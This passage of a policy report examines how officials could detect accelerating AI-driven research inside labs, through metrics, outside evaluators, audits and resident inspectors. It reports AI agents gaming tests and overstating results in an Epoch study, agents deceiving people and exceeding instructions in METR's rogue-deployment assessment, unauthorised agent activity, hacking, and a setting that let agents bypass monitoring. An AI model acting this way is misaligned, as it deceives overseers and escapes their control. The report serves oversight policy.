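The method also favours work with clear answers. OpenAI said in its September report that it left out tasks whose outcome the classifier rated uncertain. Those probably include much of the open-ended research that matters most in a takeoff, such as deciding whether a puzzling result is worth pursuing. OpenAI also found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. A company that counted those tasks as successes would report a much higher figure than one that counted only unaided work, which is a good reason for the bill to let officials ask about methods.

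### Anthropic's estimate of what Claude leads

Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.
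3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

Claude led under 1% of the work in February and about 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) divides AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks, each with its own automation rating. OpenAI classifies its agents' work by the same phases, so officials already have the beginnings of a common standard for comparing companies.

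The share of work counted as AI-led depends on where the raters draw the line between collaborating and leading, so a rise from 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. Suppose they count a task as AI-led once Claude does 90% of it. If Claude went from doing 85% of many tasks to 95%, all of them would cross the line, although Claude's contribution grew by only about an eighth. Officials could avoid this problem by asking for the share of work at every level of AI involvement.

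Claude's ratings of Claude's contribution may also be wrong, because a rater that relies on agents' own accounts of their work may give them too much credit, and models from one family may share blind spots. Outside experts could check this fairly cheaply by rating a random sample of 400 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. A sample that size would let them estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points. They could check OpenAI's classifier the same way.

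Anthropic also publicly reports that its monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of Claude agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. These figures come close to the bill's estimate of work done without human review, but they cover checks for dangerous behaviour, not how often a scientist checks an experiment's results.

### High usage without faster discovery

In late March 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $14 worth of AI a day, according to Tunguz (2026). By mid-August, the figure was more than $600 at OpenAI's list prices, and agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI cautions that progress probably won't grow as fast as these figures.

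A simple formula known as Amdahl's law shows why. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)**

If half of research is coding, and coding becomes eight times faster, research as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed. But if AI speeds up 90% of the work eightfold, research becomes 4.7 times faster. Officials can therefore learn more from the work AI can't yet do than from the speed of the work it can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the slow step at Anthropic has been human review of code.

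Inventing new methods may be harder to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports on a test of this by Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and no internet access, to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the paper describing that technique.

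Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that came only from repeated runs, the figure was 15%. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

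Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, so heavy use of AI in research coincided with weak results on this test that summer. The two are compatible because people at a company can choose the ideas and leave agents to write the code and run the experiments. That could speed up research considerably, but people would still limit the pace.

Epoch's test covers a single technique, and companies may have stronger models internally. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. A sudden jump on a test like this would be a better sign of an approaching takeoff than another rise in spending. CAISI could run such tests under the bill's second condition, but each test would need new problems. In Epoch's test, newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, and GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method.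 Using unpublished research avoids this problem, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that used two unpublished papers.

### Measures that lead and lag

Some measures would rise before a takeoff and others only once it was well under way.

| Measure | When it would probably rise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Well before | Already too high to rise much further |
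| Spending on AI per researcher | Before | Also rises with prices and enthusiasm |
| Tasks completed unaided | Before and during | Depends on which tasks researchers delegate |
| Share of research that AI leads | Before and during | Depends on ratings by the company's own model |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | During | Hard to separate from extra computing power |
| Scores on broad capability tests | During and after | Need many models and tests that remain difficult |

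The share of code written by AI is the clearest example of an early measure that has lost most of its usefulness. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's production code by the second quarter of 2026. That share can rise by less than 20 percentage points more, however much research speeds up.

Test scores have the opposite problem. Epoch AI needed results from many later models to establish that progress had accelerated in 2024. Scores are also becoming less reliable as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a November update whose title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

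Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could help fill the gap. Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training, so officials would not have to wait for the finished model. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measures, and that each commit not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

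The speed of algorithmic progress is the most direct measure of a takeoff, but estimates of it are still rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings of METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data between August and October. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

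METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. The highest estimate gives about 2.5 times the old rate, and the lowest gives barely more than 1. An official who received only the central estimate could easily be too alarmed or too calm.

Officials can't reliably infer the pace of progress from researchers' productivity either, because experts disagree about how one affects the other. Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take an increase roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that progress would double once AI made researchers' work about five times faster. A fourfold gain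 would therefore be nearly enough to double progress by Redwood's estimate, but far from enough by Anthropic's.

Because each measure can mislead, officials should look for several that move together. Rising spending alone could mean that researchers like a new tool. If spending, unaided task completion and algorithmic progress all rose in the same quarter, a takeoff would be a much more likely explanation. Officials should pay particular attention to high-level planning, because it is one of the last parts of research that people still do. OpenAI found that it still made up a minimal share of its agents' output in August, so a sharp increase would suggest that AI was taking it over.

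### Anthropic's rise in quarterly reports

The table shows a hypothetical 2026 in which Anthropic told the government what share of research Claude led, in reports sent ten days after each quarter ended. Anthropic has published figures only for February and August, so the values in between are guesses. The table assumes 1% in mid-February and 26% in mid-August, with the share growing by the same percentage each month in one column and rising in a straight line in the other.

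| Report arrives | Share at quarter's end, steady percentage growth | Share at quarter's end, straight line | What an official could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | 2% | 7% | AI leads little research; the increase may be rating error |
| July 10 | 12% | 20% | The increase is real and fast; time to ask for more detail |
| October 10 | 59% if growth continued | 32% if growth continued | AI leads a large share of research |

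Officials would have received two reports during the rise, and only the second would have made the trend clear. They would have received the August figure in October. Monthly reports would have helped because, with steady percentage growth, the share would have risen by about 70% each month, and by June 10 officials would have seen that increase in both April and May.

Even in July, an official could not have told how much faster the research itself was going. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.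 An official with a single percentage could not have settled a question on which specialists with access to internal data could disagree.

The example also depends on the figures having existed. Anthropic built its index from July's records, so it might have had nothing comparable to report in April. A law that required companies to report only metrics they already kept would have had the same problem.

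Under H.R. 10180, officials would probably have learned of the rise even later. Anthropic announced new models in April and June. If CAISI had tested both beforehand and asked the right questions, it could have received two disclosures. The first would have described how Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, which was already in internal use in February, when Claude led almost none of the research. The second would have covered work from the spring at the latest. Officials would have had to wait until Anthropic submitted another model for testing to learn about the situation as of August.

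## Outside evaluators and auditors

AI developers have shown private experts internal models and research data that no law required them to show a government. METR had access to the strongest internal models of four companies in early 2026, and six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. People with this access could notice a sharp rise in capability weeks before a quarterly summary reached a state office. Whether they could tell an official depends on their contracts and on who receives their reports.

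### METR's study of four developers

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how well it could have withstood the company's security and monitoring. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

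Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents.

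METR assessed each company as a whole, an approach it had announced the previous November (METR, 2025), so the study didn't depend on a planned release. The assessment period included February 24, when Anthropic's employees began using the still unannounced Claude Mythos Preview. METR didn't say in its summary which models Anthropic shared, but a study designed this way can give outsiders access to a model the public doesn't know about.

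METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish the job or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned a second study for late 2026. In October, METR reported that outside researchers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI has since widened that monitoring.

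The four companies had some control over what METR published. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what unpublished information METR could use. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although they saw a draft a week before publication. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

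Companies could also leave the study silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. During an internal takeoff, the company with the most to hide would have the best reason to withdraw. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges these limits and writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

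### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
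2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Because the first layer covers training, an auditor would have good grounds to ask about a model that the company hasn't released.

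The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
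| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board is also weaker than the others, because the White House says each company "will aim to" have its committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

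The auditors' findings go to the board committee. None of the four layers includes a report to the government, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor discovered that a company's research had doubled in speed, the auditor would tell the committee, but the accord would not require anyone to tell a government official.

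The task force has separately told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). But as under the state laws, a rise in capability that harms nobody probably wouldn't count as an incident.

Officials could still close this gap. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks, with "model control and accountability" among the subjects. The task force, whose 120 days end in mid-February 2027, could ask the six companies to let auditors send urgent findings to the government and the companies' boards at the same time. This would require changing six contracts but no new law.

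### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. Illinois otherwise has much the same rules as those states, including summaries of risks from internal use every three months.

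The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to developers that pass California's revenue and compute thresholds. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's main section, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

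That section contains the duties to follow a safety framework and to send the quarterly summaries, so an auditor could compare a summary with the assessments behind it. The audit does not cover the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, which is in a different section. An auditor also would not have to consider a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. A figure showing how fast the company's research was moving would be an obvious candidate. The state can also ask for access to the report, but the law allows the same redactions in that case.

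### Pay, contracts and access

The table compares METR and the two kinds of AI auditor with the auditor of a listed company's accounts, whose position US securities law defines in detail.

| | METR's 2026 study | Accord auditor | Illinois auditor | Financial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors support METR | The company hires the auditor | The developer, which can't tie payment to the results | The company, on terms set by independent directors |
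| Who can end the work? | The company, silently | The company, since the accord is voluntary | The developer, by choosing another auditor the next year | The independent directors, with public disclosure |
| What does the outsider see? | Internal models and information the company supplies | Whatever the company's contract allows | Necessary materials, perhaps only on the company's premises | Accounts and supporting records |
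| Who gets the findings? | The company, then the public | A board committee | The developer, then the state in redacted form | The directors, and in some cases the regulator |

An evaluator's independence doesn't depend only on who pays it. METR is funded by donors, but it still made concessions to companies because it needed their cooperation. It says that relying on good relationships influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. In Illinois, the developer pays its auditor but must have one every year, so it can replace a strict auditor but can't go without one.

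Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to warning a government. Under the rules METR (2026) outlined in February, information about an unreleased model, including its abilities and developer, stays with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model by an animal codename. Employees must not use inside knowledge to comment on companies. They should even avoid saying that no laboratory is close to being able to do some task, because a listener could work out what METR has seen. These precautions help explain why rival companies will all show METR their models. But a researcher who saw a startling result could not discuss it with most colleagues, and the outline describes no exception for alerting a government. A contract could add an exception by naming an official the evaluator may call and the findings that would justify the call.

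An evaluator who can run tests on a model learns more than one who reads about it. METR set its own tasks for the models, so it didn't have to rely on the companies' claims about what the models could do. Under Illinois law, a developer may require an auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law has no provision on letting the auditor use the models. An auditor limited to documents would learn of a sudden acceleration only if somebody at the company had measured and recorded it.

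### When a financial auditor must go to the regulator

Congress faced a similar problem with company accounts. Auditors sometimes found evidence of crimes, told the directors and saw nothing happen. In 1995 it added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act works out whether one probably occurred and how it might affect the accounts. The auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
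2. The auditor reports formally to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, neither management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report.
3. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send the report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't remove this duty.

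Private parties can't sue auditors over what they say in these reports, and the SEC can fine auditors who wilfully fail to send them.

A formal report that reaches the board on a Monday therefore reaches the SEC by Wednesday, even if the directors try to withhold it. But the earlier steps have no fixed deadline. An auditor might spend weeks establishing what happened and waiting to see whether management corrects it.

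Auditors rarely make the formal report. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) puts the number at fewer than ten a year. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 29 reports from 1996 to May 2003. The SEC had brought actions against eight of the companies involved and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, some after the company had fixed the problem.

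The accountants' professional body told GAO that the most likely reason for the low number of reports was that companies usually act once an auditor raises the matter. If so, the rule works mostly through the threat of a report. The other possibility is that auditors are reluctant to report their clients, and there is some evidence for this too. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, or about one for every four reports it received.

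GAO also describes a rule that would have alerted the SEC if an auditor left quietly. A company had five business days to tell the SEC that its auditor had resigned or been dismissed, and it had to disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor over accounting or the scope of the audit. The SEC received about 2,800 of these notices in the 2002 fiscal year and checked them for signs of trouble. A similar rule for AI evaluators would take little effort to follow, and an evaluator's sudden departure might be the first sign to officials that something had changed inside a company.

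Section 10A would need two changes to give warning of an internal takeoff. It applies to illegal acts, and speeding up research is legal, so the law would need a different trigger, such as a model crossing a capability threshold. It also gives management time to correct the problem first. That makes sense for a false entry in the accounts, but a company whose research has just doubled in speed probably won't see this as a problem. The auditor should therefore tell the board and the government at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would.

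### Skill, speed and dependence

Private evaluators have skills that governments are short of. METR tested models from four competing companies within a month, and later took 11 weeks with Anthropic's data to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. Evaluators can also start sooner. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire about six months after the governor signed the RAISE Act, while the six companies gave themselves four weeks to hire auditors.

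Companies may also be more open with people who can't punish them. METR says its 2026 study involved more direct access to unpublished information than previous outside evaluations, and an Anthropic employee proposed the test of Anthropic's monitoring. Officials with the power to fine a company or stop its research might have got less access.

But developers could stop being so open if evaluators had to report what they saw. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. Lawyers who follow this advice will try to keep the most worrying findings out of documents that the state can obtain. A duty on evaluators to report would have to come with a duty on developers to grant access, or developers would show evaluators less.

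There are also few people who can do this work. Financial auditors know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but an AI auditor must also judge whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work. Illinois lets audit firms hire outside specialists, which will help, but the firms will compete with developers for them. All six companies are looking for auditors in the same month, and some may settle for a firm that can confirm that a control exists but can't judge whether it would stop a capable model.

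The accord's most serious defect as a source of warnings is that it relies on directors. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Independent directors might have taken the warnings more seriously, but they have a duty to the company and might hesitate to tell the government about a research lead worth many billions of dollars.

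Private experts are therefore better placed to find and interpret the evidence than to get it to the government. They could do both if the law let them report directly to officials. The alternative is to put government staff inside the company, which removes the need for an intermediary but requires the government to find the experts itself.

### Warning time with continuous access and annual audits

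The table applies the rule for warning in time, again with 5 days for officials to understand a report and 15 to act. In the first two columns, an evaluator with continuous access reviews measures of internal research every week. The first column assumes a duty to tell officials within 72 hours. In the second, the evaluator tells only a board committee, which meets every three months and chooses to inform officials within three days. The third column is based on METR's study and assumes it is repeated every six months. METR published the study on May 19, 64 days after the assessment period ended. The last column assumes that an Illinois auditor takes 60 days after the end of the year to write a report and that the developer uses all of its 30 days to forward it.

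| Length of takeoff | Continuous access, direct to officials | Continuous access, through the board | Study every six months | Annual audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | 1 | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| 90 days | 1 | 74% | 3% | 0 |
| 180 days | 1 | 1 | 53% | 19% |

The first column describes an arrangement that doesn't yet exist, and it assumes that the first weekly check after a takeoff starts will detect the takeoff. If the signs took 20 days to appear, even weekly checks would detect a 30-day takeoff too late, though they would still detect a 60-day takeoff in time.

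Faster auditors would raise the figures in the last column only slightly. If the Illinois auditor finished on the final day of the year, the chance of a timely warning of a 90-day takeoff would rise from zero to 11%. If writing took the full 60 days, a takeoff would have to last 475 days, or nearly 16 months, for an annual audit to be certain to reveal it in time.

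## Government staff inside the developer

A government employee working inside a developer could report a finding the same day, without needing a contract's permission or a board's agreement. One proposal is for government evaluators to work at the company permanently, with access to its internal models and the dashboards its researchers use. The other is for the government to give security clearances to named company employees, or post a cleared official to the company, so that sensitive findings could pass quickly in both directions. No US agency has announced a post of either kind at an AI developer.

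A government employee inside the developer might have a lot to report. Leicht notes in *Send Them In* that a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally.

### Who has proposed what

AI companies have pledged to host private evaluators, not government officials. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host an outside team permanently. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and the right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four private assessors, but according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

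*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Evaluators would work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would take a serious concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board. They would go to a government body only in exceptional cases where the company had failed to respond. Letting the company respond first, as the rule for financial auditors does, would delay a warning to the government by days during a takeoff.

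GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* comes closer to proposing a government post inside the developer. Its model is bank supervisors, who can read internal documents, interview employees at all levels, examine new products before launch and require changes. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* adds that working on site is only one possible feature of supervision. Rights to information and long experience of one company also matter, and officials could have both while working elsewhere.

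Leicht wants permanent overseers who report directly to government agencies, but argues that they should not be officials. Agencies are still fighting over who runs AI policy, so expertise built in one of them could be wasted if another won. Company staff already trust private evaluators and might be less open with officials. Leicht also thinks government staff inside companies would be too intrusive, and compares the idea to the Chinese Communist Party's role in Chinese firms. These are good reasons to start with private evaluators, but the government would still need staff to receive their reports and decide what to do.

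Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell employees with security clearances and relevant government agencies about a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards before using it internally. In return, the government might offer access to energy or help with security. RAND has outlined a looser arrangement in which companies regulate themselves but exchange intelligence and technical expertise with the government.

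AI developers probably already have employees with security clearances, because they need them for classified work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies in 2025. But a clearance for work on a defence contract doesn't oblige an employee to tell the government about internal models. A liaison would also help the government share information with the company. The NSA's benchmark for hacking skills is classified, so officials may be unable to explain a worrying score to a company unless someone there has a clearance.

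### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Each plant has at least two. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and forbid the operator's staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC has traditionally limited postings to seven years so that inspectors don't become too close to their hosts. Residents can't close a plant themselves, but they report to a regional office, and the NRC can then order a shutdown.

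In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure coolant. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had worked at the plant throughout. Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion, such as rust clogging air filters and acid deposits on the lid, but had not recognised their importance or fully passed on the information.

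The NRC was also slow to act on a risk it did recognise. In August 2001 it had asked plants of this type to check for cracks that could cause such leaks, and it wanted high-risk plants to do so by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February.

AI companies have had the same difficulty recognising what they see. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The engineers had full access and still took about two months, so a government official working alongside them would not necessarily have understood it sooner.

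### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners have stronger powers than most inspectors and use them more often. Charnock and colleagues note that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which was less than half that size, and assigned it a dedicated team of examiners. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, shows how much the team knew before the bank failed.

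| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on how the bank manages its cash |
| August 2022 | They downgrade its governance and begin preparing an agreement that would require improvements |
| November 2022 | They issue a finding on how it models interest-rate risk |
| March 8, 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital |
| March 9, 2023 | Customers withdraw about $42 billion |
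| March 10, 2023 | Customers try to withdraw another $100 billion, and regulators close the bank |

The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers had. The examiners had known of serious weaknesses for 16 months, and the agreement was still unfinished after seven months of work. The run took less than two days. The review called the Federal Reserve's approach "too deliberative", because examiners kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus when they already had grounds to act.

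Credit Suisse collapsed the same month. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Swiss regulator had raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one.

These cases show that resident staff would shorten the wait for the next report and the time needed to file it. They might also interpret the evidence faster, because they would know what was normal at that company. They would not speed up the decision that follows, which their superiors make elsewhere, with lawyers, rival agencies and the company's executives taking part.

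Governments can decide quickly. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic considered the measure excessive, and a company that expects such measures has a reason to keep officials away from its research. Both sides would do better to agree in advance on what follows an alarm. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written procedure for raising concerns, with a time limit for each step and a short public list of actions that supervisors could halt, such as starting a training run above a stated size. A first alarm could have milder consequences, such as daily instead of weekly data and a meeting with senior officials within 48 hours.

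### What to look at each week

The minimum programme that Charnock and colleagues recommend covers the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls on them and the alignment of models. All three concern whether agents behave and whether the company would notice if they didn't. An evaluator could find them in good order while research was speeding up tenfold. To notice a takeoff, a resident would need different information:

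| Weekly information | What might raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| Every model in internal use, its start date and its permissions | A new model that staff quickly adopt for research |
| Share of research computing power used by AI-led work | The share doubles within a month |
| Scores on unpublished research problems that the resident sets | A jump between one model and the next |
| Computing power needed to train a small test model to a fixed standard | A fall much steeper than usual |
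| Share of changes to training code that a person reviews | A sharp fall while the number of changes rises |

The alarm levels are illustrative. The small test model would be the most direct measure, because better training methods would reduce its cost even if the company never started a large run. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, the cost would fall by about 3% a week. If progress doubled in speed, it would fall by about 7% a week, and a resident might need a month of readings to be sure the difference wasn't chance. If a year's progress happened in 30 days, the cost would fall by about a third in a week, which would be hard to miss. But the resident would learn little about reinforcement learning from the test, as with pretraining loss.

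The resident would also need to check the company's figures against raw records. The private evaluators Anthropic hosted earlier in 2026 found that changing a single setting could make agents' activity bypass the company's monitoring. A dashboard built on the same labels as the monitoring would have missed that activity too.

At the NRC's minimum of two resident inspectors per site, five frontier developers would need only ten inspectors. But two people could not read all of a developer's records unaided. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident, they had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. Resident inspectors would need a similar budget, and AI tools that the company's own models could not influence.

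### Capture, leaks, searches and secrecy

People who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to see its problems as the company does. Rosenbacke et al. argue that bank supervision works because supervisors aren't paid by the bank and have known steps for escalating a concern to people with real power. Leicht adds that evaluators can be tougher once the government requires their presence, since the company can no longer send them away. Rotating staff also helps, though every seven years is far too infrequent in a field that changes this fast. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues based outside the company periodically review the resident staff's findings, which would preserve some independence without losing the residents' experience.

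Officials can also come under pressure from their own government, as CAISI's informal reporting to the White House suggests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The NRC is also a less reassuring model than it used to be. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* argues that a series of 2025 executive orders reduced the commission's independence. Political appointees would find it harder to suppress warnings if residents sent each one to a congressional committee as well as to their agency.

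Companies worry more about their trade secrets, because a resident would see methods worth billions of dollars to a rival. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed laptops, activity logs, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. Some senior bank examiners already must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators could be a smaller risk than the company's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Rotating residents between companies increases the risk, because a resident who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would bring knowledge of Anthropic's methods. A year at headquarters between postings would reduce that risk.

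Software could limit what residents need to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an AI system could screen a company's code and experiment logs and show inspectors only the relevant findings. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system had checked everything and that nobody had tampered with it.

A law that forced companies to accept residents would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. The exception for closely regulated industries probably wouldn't cover AI development today, because in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four industries that it had recognised as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms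 dealing, mining and car junkyards.

The company's consent avoids the Fourth Amendment problem, and the government could ask for it in return for federal contracts. A statute could also list the records that residents may see and let the company challenge other demands in court before facing a penalty. Under *Barlow's*, inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of a violation if they show that they are following a neutral inspection plan. The parties should agree in advance on what data the company will provide each week, because a court case begun during a takeoff could easily last longer than the takeoff itself.

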